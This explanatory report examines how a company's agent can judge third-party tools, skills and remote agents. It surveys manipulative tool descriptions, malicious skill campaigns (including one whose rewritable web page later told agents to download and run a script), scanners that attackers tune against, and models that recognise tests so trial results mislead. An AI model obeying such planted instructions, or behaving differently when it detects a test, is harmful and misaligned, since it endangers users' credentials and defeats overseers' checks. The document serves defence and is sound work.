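A directory doesn't have to settle that dispute if it can limit how much the wording affects the choice. None of the studies described here tested the first five defences below against a seller who knew about them and adapted.

| Defence | Main cost | How a seller could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting descriptions neutrally | A model call for every new description, and some lost detail | Replace slogans with false facts, which survive rewriting |
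| Fixed fields | Agreeing on fields for each trade, and checking the entries | Enter false values |
| Random order | Losing the ranking by relevance | Enter many copies of the same agent |
| Ranking on measured results | Running tests and repeating them after updates; new sellers have no record | Recognise the tests, or submit false reports from fake customers |
| Human choice | Delay and staff time | Write advertising that persuades people |
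| A model that screens descriptions | A model call for every description, and honest sellers wrongly blocked | Tune the text until the screening model passes it |

Wang's experiment gives the best evidence on fixed fields. The figures show how often nano chose the capable tool when the other tool's numeric limit was too small:

| | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Limits stated in prose | 84% | 49% |
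| Limits stated in fields | 88% | 75% |

Fields removed much of the effect of praise, but made little difference when there was none. For mini, the format alone didn't help, while deleting the sales text raised correct picks by 13 points. Fields also let ordinary software do part of the choosing. If tariffs.example has to enter its maximum of 25 as a number, a simple program can reject it for a job of 40 before a model reads anything.

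In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), stating each tool's access level and cost also made models less likely to pick tools with more access than a task needed. Such picks fell by 3 points on GPT-5.2 and 19 on Qwen3.5. This benefit depends on accurate entries, and Wang didn't test how a registry would verify those entries.

Randomizing the order of candidates corrects only for the effect of position. If two identical tools get 86% and 14% of the picks because of their positions, shuffling gives each 50% over many requests. Wang's 43- and 44-point effects of praise are already averages over both orders, so shuffling would not reduce them.

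Faghih and colleagues doubt that training models to resist edited descriptions would be enough, because a description need not match what the tool does. They propose giving models records of how tools performed for other agents, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. For example, a directory could test each customs-code classifier on 200 products with known codes and publish the share it got right. Models would probably use such a figure, since adding star ratings in Wang's less formal tests cut how often they chose the tool with the sales-heavy description by 13 to 42 percentage points.

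Labels and warnings take less effort but are less reliable. A "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points on four of five models and had almost no effect on the fifth, DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the agent's standing instructions that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude, whose choices changed by 12 percentage points.

A screening model has to catch bad descriptions without blocking many good ones. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 282. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 129, which would make it useless as an automatic gate. When Guirao Aguilera and colleagues inserted attacks into real cards, the best model caught 97%. Some of these attacks addressed the screening model itself, as an attacker who expected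 screening might do, but the test didn't include attackers who could keep revising a card until it passed.

ToolHijacker shows that tuned tool descriptions can get past defenses. Shi and colleagues tested it against filters, including one that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. When set to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest descriptions, this filter missed 86% of the hostile descriptions from the version of the attack that writes fluent text. StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to ignore instructions in outside data, also failed to stop the attack.

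Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes purchases. The freight company could let its agent choose any candidate for a trial with one invented product, but require an employee's approval before the agent sends real products or pays. The employee should see each candidate's limits, price and test results, because repeating the sellers' descriptions would expose the employee to the same advertising as the agent.

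## Inspecting tools and skills before use

Suppose the freight agent picks codes.example, which also offers a skill to go with its classifier. The skill contains a page of instructions for describing products clearly and a short program that formats the descriptions. The freight company can't read the remote classifier's code, but it can download the skill and examine every file before its agent loads the skill.

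Inspecting a skill before use is worthwhile because the skill works with whatever access the agent has. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can therefore act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. For example, a malicious skill from codes.example could read the shipment records without breaking into anything.

### Origin and source

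The company would first check the skill's signature and origin. Package stores took years to offer such controls. According to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, npm introduced its current signatures in July 2022 and signed records of how a package was built in October 2023, but skills had no comparable controls.

The best-studied skill marketplace is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. The Hacker News reported that in early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. Signing was still only a proposal at the end of May, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026).

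As with a signed Agent Card, a signature would reveal tampering. It would also reveal an impostor if the company already knows the real publisher's key, but it wouldn't show whether the publisher is honest.

The next check compares the package with its public source code. Reviewers often read the source, but users run the built package, which may differ. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, calls such a mismatch a classic supply-chain attack. A reviewer can rebuild the package and compare hashes, or rely on provenance, a signed record of the package's source and build process.

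A package can pass an origin check and still contain malicious code that isn't in its public source. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes paperclip-ai, a Python package whose public source code looked harmless. The project's automated process logged in to PyPI, the main public store for Python software, and uploaded the package, but it hadn't built the package from that source. The attacker had prepared the uploaded file by hand and included a program for stealing credentials.

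Comparing a package with its source adds little for a text-only skill because the two are the same files. It also doesn't catch harmful code in the public source that nobody has noticed.

### Scanning the code and reading the instructions

A code scanner compares files with known malware and searches them for risky patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. ClawHub uses VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines and similar tools. PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk* explains that ClawHub computes each package's hash and looks for an existing verdict. If there is none, VirusTotal scans the whole package. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks downloads, and rescans it later in case a threat emerges after publication.

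Such a scan can miss a skill that has no harmful files of its own. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that many malicious ClawHub skills looked clean but told the agent to download and run a harmful program from elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security, which sells security products, found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 26% of the skills it flagged, but found none with code that runs on installation or import.

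A language model can read a skill's instructions and compare them with its stated purpose. In April 2026, a small OpenAI model reviewed a web-design skill for ClawHub (2026) and marked it "suspicious". Following the instructions required a secret key and might install other packages, but the skill's entry mentioned neither. A search for known malware would probably have missed this mismatch.

Legitimate skills do many of the same things as malicious ones. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a paper about a library of skills for researchers, describes a recurring false alarm in which scanner rules flag a skill for reading its own access key and contacting its own service. It therefore asks readers to verify each finding before acting on it. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for office documents contain a script that changes how another program loads its code. That would be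 alarming in a skill from an unknown source, but the scanner's model largely accepted the explanation written in the script, and a model that accepts such explanations will also accept some false ones.

Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* shows that some characters are invisible to human reviewers on screen but readable to certain models.

Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past ClawHub's scanners, a scanner from the network company Cisco, and all three scanners used by skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. Three of its four skills took less than an hour to plan and build. An attacker with access to a scanner can keep revising a skill until it passes, so a scanner's success rate on known attacks overstates how well it will do against a patient attacker.

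### Trying the skill and keeping the tested copy

The company can also run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated computer with nothing valuable on it. It could supply invented shipment records and fake passwords, have an agent prepare a few products, and record every file the agent opens and every address it contacts. If the agent sends the fake passwords to a stranger, the company knows the skill is unsafe, even if its instructions look harmless.

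Trying out a tool or skill reveals only the behaviour that the trial triggers. Koi (2026), a company that sells software security, found two ClawHub skills with a hidden command that ran only when the user searched a prediction market. A tester who installed them but never searched would have seen nothing wrong.

After these checks, the company can pin the skill, which means recording a hash of its files and letting the agent load only files that match. Pinning protects against a bait-and-switch update, in which a publisher gets a harmless resource through review and then makes it harmful. The antivirus company ESET warns that a publisher could turn a skill malicious for one day and restore it before anyone notices. Pinning would block the malicious version, but it would also block security fixes.

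### How many skills are malicious

In early February 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them, or 12%, malicious. It attributed 335 of those to what looked like a single campaign, whose skills told users to install a fake prerequisite that stole passwords and other data. Without that campaign, the figure would be 6 out of 2,522, or 0.2%. The 12% therefore mostly reflects how many skills one attacker uploaded to a small marketplace. Unit 42 cites a higher early estimate, about 17%, from the security company Bitdefender.

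Later counts of larger collections found that a far smaller share of skills were malicious. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that ESET found over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000. Two months earlier, ESET had found about 600 among 60,000. The number of malicious skills rose about fivefold while their share fell from 1% to 0.3%, probably in part because ESET had begun scanning many more sources.

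*MalSkills* (2026) searched 150,108 skills from seven registries with an automated detector and flagged 620. Human reviewers confirmed that 400 of these were malicious, including 262 from three registries that claimed to run security checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and, in a sample that people reviewed, found 82 with deliberately hidden malicious behavior. It counted security testing tools separately, since they may contain attack code for legitimate reasons. Both totals are minimums because nobody reviewed the skills that the detectors didn't flag.

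| Who counted | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 (sells scanning) | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 (sells scanning) | over 10,700 | 824 | about 8% |
| ESET, May 2026, reported by Help Net Security (sells scanning) | nearly 900,000 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| ClawHub's automated review, May 2026, reported by Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
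| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | at least 0.3% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 | at least 0.06% |

Two other large studies don't help establish the rate. Ox Security analysed 542,207 components between July and October 2026, but these included npm packages, Python packages and MCP servers as well as skills. The percentages in Infosecurity Magazine mostly describe components Ox had already flagged. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 submitted skills, but VirusTotal also supplies scanning, and people may be more likely to submit skills they already distrust.

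### Scanners that disagree

ClawHub's automated review classified 206 skills as malicious and another 25,504, more than a third of the total, as "suspicious". To see how such verdicts arise, Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on the same 67,453 skills. They work mainly for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and the chipmaker NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, SkillSpector. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three scanners. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

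Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly looks for malware in the files, and flagged 150 of the 206 skills labeled malicious. SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. It flagged only 14 of the skills labeled malicious, but 19,209 of those labeled suspicious. These figures don't show which scanner is right, because a language model assigned the labels after seeing the scanners' results.

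*Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. A marketplace would block 33 of these skills if it required all five scanners to flag a skill, and 2,370 if it required at least two.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Two people with security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. Each scanner had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, a category that was not limited to malicious skills. The results apply to the 276 skills whose exact files Xiong and Zhang could recover, not to the whole marketplace.

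### What a warning is worth

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The share of its warnings that are right depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. For 10,000 skills, the calculation is:

```text
                          1% malicious    12% malicious
malicious skills                  100            1,200
  flagged (95%)                    95            1,140
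good skills                     9,900            8,800
  wrongly flagged (5%)            495              440

all flags                         590            1,580
flags that are right      95/590 = 16%    1,140/1,580 = 72%
```

On ClawHub in early February, about three in four of the scanner's warnings would have been correct. If 1% of skills were malicious, five in six warnings would be false alarms, and if 0.3% were, about nineteen in twenty would be. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss warnings without reading them.

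A clean result looks more reassuring, assuming attackers don't test their skills against the scanner first. If 1% of skills are malicious, the scanner passes 9,410 skills, of which only 5 are malicious. But if an attacker revises a skill until the scanner passes it, the 95% detection rate no longer applies to that skill.

Real scanners tend to do worse than the example on at least one of the two rates. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 good skills. It caught 73 of the malicious ones but also flagged 33 of the good ones. Adding a small language model to the scanner raised the false alarms to 40 and slightly lowered the share of malicious skills it caught. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested several detectors on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 good skills. The last two columns below apply the same formula to their results:

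| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Good skills flagged | Flags that are right at 1% | Flags that are right at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 5% | 16% | 72% |
| Cisco, in *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% | 2% | 18% |
| Most balanced detector in *MalSkillBench* | 87% | 16% | 5% | 43% |
| Snyk, in *MalSkillBench* | 29% | 2% | 12% | 66% |
| VirusTotal, in *MalSkillBench* | 22% | 0.1% | 69% | 97% |

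VirusTotal's warnings are the most reliable, but it missed nearly four out of five malicious skills. Its 69% precision is also based on only four false alarms, and eight would have lowered it to 52%. Results also depend on which skills are tested. VirusTotal caught 88% of the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* that came from real marketplaces, perhaps because antivirus companies already knew many of them.

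These rates make it hard for a marketplace to block skills automatically, but a single company can investigate the alarms by hand. If the freight company considers five new skills a month, even Cisco's scanner would give an employee only about three false alarms to investigate. Trail of Bits recommends that organisations let their agents use only skills from a collection that someone has curated in this way.

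### A test skill whose link changed

A skill called brand-landingpage shows how a harmless file can pass inspection and still lead to harm. The security company AIR built it as an experiment and presented it as a way to create a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars (users' marks of approval). The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

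Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file and the record of its submission and found no harmful code. The instructions told the agent to treat the online Stitch documentation as authoritative, install any missing software it described, and spare the user the technical details. An honest developer could write the same instructions for a new tool, but the documentation link led to a domain that AIR owned, not to Google's website.

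At first, that address showed the genuine Stitch documentation. AIR tested the skill with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh. The scanners examined only the files in the package, and all of them marked the skill as safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

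AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace when it published the result. The weakness exists whatever the number, because a scan of the package doesn't cover a page that its owner can rewrite.

### A real campaign on skills.sh

In July 2026, an attacker used a bait-and-switch update to steal credentials. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, traced the campaign to a GitHub user called karli-paperclip. This user copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, together with its skills, into an account named getpaperclipai. The genuine account is paperclipai. Zenity Labs reconstructed the following timeline:

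| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates the look-alike account and copies the project. |
| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs. The skill files are still exact copies of the originals. |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the project. |
| 11 July | The attacker puts a harmful setup guide in seven places. The skills reach number 8 on the daily trending list. |
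| 13 July | The attacker uploads a malicious package to PyPI, and defenders find it in under two hours. |
| 20 July | The attacker uploads a second package, paperclip-ai, and defenders find it within an hour. |
| 1 August | Zenity finds the skills, which are still trending. |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub have removed them, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. |

The setup guide contained a command for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services. The main skill files described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the main files would have missed the harmful command, and so would a tester whose sandbox already had Paperclip running.

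The harmful skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, whereas defenders found the same attacker's Python packages within an hour or two. By August, the displayed install counts totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attacker affected, and the total isn't a count of victims, because one user can install several skills from the family and the counter doesn't identify unique users.

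Users still have to delete installed copies of malicious skills by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The article also reports that Zenity found hundreds of empty names apparently reserved for future attacks.

Pinning would have helped a company that reviewed the skills between 5 and 10 July, when the files were harmless, but not one that first pinned them on 12 July, when they were harmful. Checking the origin could have protected both companies, if they had compared the account name with the one on Paperclip's website.

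### How often malicious components start out clean

Ox Security's figures suggest that such a switch is less common than being malicious from the start. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed, but doesn't specify what the 82% is a share of. It can't be all 542,207 components, because most of the open-source software in the study would then be malicious. The figure follows two others about MCP servers, so it may cover only the servers that Ox judged malicious, or malicious components of all four kinds. Either way, about 18% of the malicious items had a clean version first.

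The true share of switches could be higher, because the first version Ox observed may not be the first the publisher released. If Ox had first looked at the Paperclip skills on 12 July, it would have recorded them as malicious from the start. Comparing versions would also miss AIR's method, because AIR changed a web page, not the skill file.

The 82% is also a share of components, not users. A skill that stays harmless while it gains popularity can reach far more people than one that defenders catch on its first day. A check before installation should therefore catch many bad components, if the scanner recognises them, but the few that turn harmful later may do much of the damage.

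### Instructions behind a live address

Pinning can't stop AIR's method. Suppose the skill from codes.example tells the agent to follow the current setup notes on the company's website. The freight company reviews the skill on Monday and pins it:

```text
                     Monday                     Friday
skill file           "Follow the notes at       "Follow the notes at
                      codes.example/setup"       codes.example/setup"
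hash of skill file   matches                    matches
page at the address  lists units of measure     tells the agent to

install a program
```

The hash covers the web address written in the skill's file but not the page at that address. The page's operator can change it at any time, and the agent will still load the skill as an approved copy. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation warns that skills which fetch outside content are risky for this reason. ESET estimates that fewer than 1% of skills actively look for new instructions from unverified sources on the internet. That could still mean several hundred skills on a marketplace the size of ClawHub, which had 65,175 in June.

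The simplest remedy is to copy the page into the skill, review it and pin both together. The company then has to review the page again whenever it changes, which might be acceptable for units of measure but awkward for customs rules that change often.

A check at run time can examine the page the agent actually fetches and the program it is about to run. VirusTotal (2026) describes software that adds such a check to two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. The software automatically submits unknown compiled programs for analysis, but never scripts or text, which could contain private data. By default, the agent keeps working if VirusTotal is unreachable. An optional setting blocks files, but only those whose exact hash VirusTotal has already flagged.

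AIR's script would probably have passed this check, because nobody has flagged the hash of a newly written script. A rule restricting what the skill can do would work better. If the freight company's software prevents this skill from installing or running anything beyond its original program, AIR's method fails whether or not a scanner recognises the script. Limiting the skill to addresses at codes.example wouldn't be enough, because Friday's instructions come from there.

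## Judging a remote agent whose code cannot be read

The freight company can inspect a skill from codes.example, but the classifier runs on the operator's computers. The company sees only what it sends and what comes back, so it has to judge the agent by indirect evidence, such as a licence, the results of trial jobs, a report from the hardware or other customers' ratings.

Honest operators can lose out when callers have no evidence of an agent's quality. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares agents to used cars, whose buyers can't tell good ones from bad ones ("lemons"). An operator who invests in reliability publishes much the same description as one who exaggerates, so the investment earns nothing extra. Asking the agents how good they are doesn't help, because language models judge their own competence poorly.

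### Credentials and their issuers

Suppose a customs authority issues its licences as verifiable credentials, the kind of signed claim that NANDA relies on. A credential for codes.example might contain:

```text
issuer      customs-authority.example
subject     did:web:codes.example
claim       licensed customs broker
expires     31 December 2026
signature   <made with the authority's private key>
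```

The freight agent verifies the signature and the expiry date, and checks that the authority hasn't withdrawn the licence. It also confirms that the subject is the agent it is talking to, since anyone can copy a credential.

Deciding whether to believe the issuer is harder. Anyone can create a key pair and call themselves a customs authority. The freight company could store the real authority's key in advance, but it would need a key for every country and every private certifier it might meet. It could instead accept any issuer that a larger body has approved, but then it would have to trust that body's approvals.

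Even a genuine licence covers only what the issuer examined. A customs authority may have tested a broker's knowledge years before the broker set up an agent. The licence lets the freight company complain to a regulator about the broker, but it doesn't show that the broker's software assigns the right codes.

### InterSAGE

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller system of credentials that would work alongside MCP and A2A. A Global Agent Registry acts as a certificate authority and signs an identity card for each agent. The card links the agent's key to its developer, its operator, a hash of its code and the environment it runs in. It also lists every permission the agent could ever be given, such as reading files or using the network.

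Every skill or tool that the agent advertises then needs a credential of its own. If codes.example uses a commercial tariff database, for example, the database company signs a credential that names codes.example as an authorised user. Before dealing with codes.example, the freight agent makes four checks:

| Check | What the caller confirms | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The database company signed the credential | Forgery |
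| Subject | The credential names the agent that presents it | Use of another agent's credential |
| Permissions | The tool needs no more access than the identity card allows | Advertising a tool the agent may not use |
| Freshness | The credential hasn't expired and the issuer hasn't withdrawn it | Use of an old authorisation |

Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent can't advertise capabilities it doesn't possess. This holds only if "capability" means having a skill installed or being allowed to use a tool. The credential shows that codes.example is allowed to query the tariff database, but not that it does so for every product or interprets the results correctly.

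Credentials for skills prove even less, because the skill's own author issues them and the registry's endorsement is optional. The operator of codes.example could write a skill called "expert customs classification", sign the credential itself and pass all four checks. A caller could insist on endorsed skills, but it would need to know what the registry tests before endorsing one.

The registry checks the hash of the agent's code when it issues the identity card. After that, assurance depends on a "kernel", protected software that holds the agent's private key and signs on its behalf. Zou and colleagues assume that the kernel behaves as specified, but a stranger's agent may have its kernel on the stranger's own computer. At the lowest of their three levels of protection, the key is an ordinary file with restricted access, which the computer's owner could probably read. The highest level keeps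 the key in special hardware.

InterSAGE also restricts the permissions that agents pass to one another and keeps signed records of their actions. It does not try to secure what Zou and colleagues call "cognitive correctness", so an agent with valid credentials can still reason badly or obey a prompt injection. They describe the work as a positioning paper. They claim that their security analysis proves the main properties, but they leave formal proofs, speed measurements and trials against attackers to later work. They also acknowledge that compromising the registry would be catastrophic.

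### What a run of successful trials shows

The freight company can test ability more directly by sending products whose codes it already knows. Suppose codes.example gets a share *p* of products wrong. The chance that it gets *n* trial products right in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect run, set that chance to 5%:

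```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
          ≈ 3/n             (because ln 0.05 ≈ −3)
```

With any higher error rate, a perfect run would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The last column below applies each limit to the company's real job of 40 products:

| Correct trials in a row | Error rate is below | Chance of at least one error in 40 products, at that rate |
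|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 98% |
| 300 | 1% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4% |

300 correct trials support the claim that the error rate is under 1%, but the company could still face a one-in-three chance of an error somewhere in its declaration. Showing that this chance is below 5% would take about 2,340 correct trials. A single error in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

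The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the trial products resemble the real ones. Three hundred correct codes for cotton shirts are weak evidence that the agent can classify industrial chemicals. The company could pick trial products at random from its own past declarations, which would give a realistic mix.

Few companies would run hundreds of trials for one small job. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes checking agents' claimed abilities and storing the results as tamper-resistant receipts that other callers can use. This spreads the work of testing across callers, but a receipt doesn't cover later versions of the agent. An operator can also learn the answers if the same test products are used repeatedly.

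### Agents that recognise a trial

Trials are misleading if an agent treats them differently from real work, and current models are fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work for users, then showed them to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally.

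One study measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) beat that company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones by the models' internal activity.

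Neither result shows that a model would work harder on a customs trial. Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, not whether they then act differently, and many of the tests were short question-and-answer exercises. A trial that looks like an ordinary order should be harder to recognise than those exercises.

Even if none of its models can recognize a test, the operator could cheat by using its best one for every new customer's first few hundred products and a cheaper one afterwards. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of companies that sell access to models, lists detecting test queries among the ways a dishonest provider could evade an audit.

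A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent recognises a share *r* of the trials and gets all of those right:

```text
error rate in trials = (1 − r) × real error rate

real error rate is below  (3/n) / (1 − r)

n = 300, r = 0      1%
n = 300, r = 0.5    2%
n = 300, r = 0.9    10%
```

If the agent recognises every trial, the results put no limit at all on its real error rate.

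The best remedy is to make trials part of the real work. The freight company could add five products whose codes it already knows to every order, worded like the rest. If the agent's error rate rose to 20% after an update, the company would have a 67% chance of seeing at least one error in a single order and a 96% chance over three orders. An agent with a 1% error rate would also get one of the five wrong in about 5% of orders, so the company shouldn't drop a service after one mistake. These hidden checks also catch an agent that gets worse later, which a trial before the first order can't.

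### Detecting a swapped model

An operator may also say which language model its agent uses. Customers have good reason to check this, at least in the grey market for models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. The study tested 24 endpoints (addresses each advertised as providing a particular model) from three such services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models.

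Customers also got worse answers. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly, while the shadow versions answered about 37% correctly. These rates apply to three unofficial resellers and shouldn't be generalized to all agent operators. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and that a provider may change models after passing a test.

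It is harder to catch a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that needs only the text of the replies and a copy of the claimed model. The tester sends 200 requests and has the copy calculate how surprising each reply is:

```text
z = (surprise of the reply − surprise expected from this model)
    / standard deviation of the surprise
```

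Honest providers run the same model with different settings, which shifts all the scores together. The test adjusts for this shift, then counts the replies with a *z* above 3. Too many such replies suggest that another model wrote some of them. The threshold comes from running the copy under 16 to 19 sets of legitimate settings.

On 26 honest endpoints, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. When a substitute wrote one reply in ten, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. An adapted version of the earlier test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected none of these substitutions in the two main comparisons that included it.

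The new test can also miss substitutions. When the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, the test never detected the swap if one reply in ten was replaced, and detected it only 7% of the time if one in four was replaced.

The freight company probably couldn't use this test on codes.example. It would need a copy of the model, which rules out most commercial models. It would also need the full text the model received, including the operator's private instructions and any tariff data the agent had looked up. A customs code is also a very short reply to analyse. The operator of codes.example is in a better position to test its own supplier, and could have an independent auditor publish the result.

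### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. It is designed to stop even the computer's administrator from reading or altering a program inside it. When the program loads, the processor hashes it and can later sign a report containing that hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

To use this, the freight agent sends codes.example a random number. codes.example returns a signed report containing that number, the program's hash and the public key for the connection. The number shows that the report is new, and the key ties it to this connection. After checking the manufacturer's certificate, the freight agent has good evidence of which program is at the other end, which neither a signed card nor an ANS registration can provide.

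The hash is useful to the freight company only if the company knows which code produces it. If the operator publishes the code, the company can build the program and compare hashes. An operator that wants to keep its code private could instead show it to an auditor, who signs a statement about the version with that hash. If the operator then changes the program, the hash changes and the auditor's statement no longer applies.

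The report covers only what was measured when the program loaded. If codes.example forwards each product to a model on another company's computers, the hash doesn't identify that model. If the program downloads its instructions after it starts, the operator can change them without changing the hash, just as AIR changed the web page behind its skill. The report also doesn't show whether the classifier running in the TEE is any good.

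The protection has failed several times. In 2018, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted the keys Intel's SGX processors used to sign their reports. Anyone with such a key could forge a report for a program that wasn't running. Intel issued fixes. But in 2025 another group described TEE.fail, which recovered secret keys from newer Intel and AMD systems by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

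The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server. A remote hacker lacks that access, but attestation here is meant to check the operator, who may own the server. If the operator rents the server from a large cloud company, the attack becomes much harder, but the freight company then has to trust the cloud company. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes TEEs as a possible way to prove which model is running, but notes that providers have to adopt them. A caller can't use attestation to check an agent whose operator doesn't take part.

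### Scoring an agent by its reports

Other customers may already know whether codes.example is any good. A simple way to combine their reports is this formula, where *s* is the number of good reports and *f* the number of bad ones:

```text
score = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

no reports                  1/2      = 0.50
90 good, 10 bad            91/102    = 0.89
200 invented good reports  201/202   = 0.995
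```

The formula adds one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, so a new agent starts at 0.5 and a single good report doesn't earn a perfect score. It works well when the reports are honest, but with false reports, an agent that has never served anyone can outscore an honest one with 100 real customers. Eight invented good reports are enough to give it a score of 9/10 = 0.90. A rival could also file 81 invented bad reports about the honest agent and push its score below a newcomer's.

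Security researchers call false identities of this kind Sybil identities. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analyses them in a network whose members know one another only through messages. A member can't see whether two names belong to two computers or one, so it has to set a test that one computer couldn't pass for both names, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But someone with ten times the computing power of an ordinary member can pass as ten members. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, an attacker can reuse the same computer to create any number of names.

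Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't prevent Sybil attacks, in which one attacker uses many identities, because an attacker with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for the rest. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination. A registry that anyone can join anonymously therefore can't assume that each good report comes from a different satisfied customer.

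### ERC-8004 in practice

ERC-8004 is the largest public experiment with this problem among agents. It is a proposed standard for recording agents and their reputations on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and compatible chains. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* reports that people from the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency companies MetaMask and Coinbase wrote the proposal.

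The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The number is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer could acquire an agent's good record with it. The Reputation Registry stores scores from clients, each with short labels for what the client measured. The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as repeating the agent's work or verifying a report from a TEE.

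In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry in the first two registries on three chains, from the launch in late January 2026 to 13 May. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the chains, so the strongest of the three kinds of evidence was missing.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
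| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no declared evidence of a transaction or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
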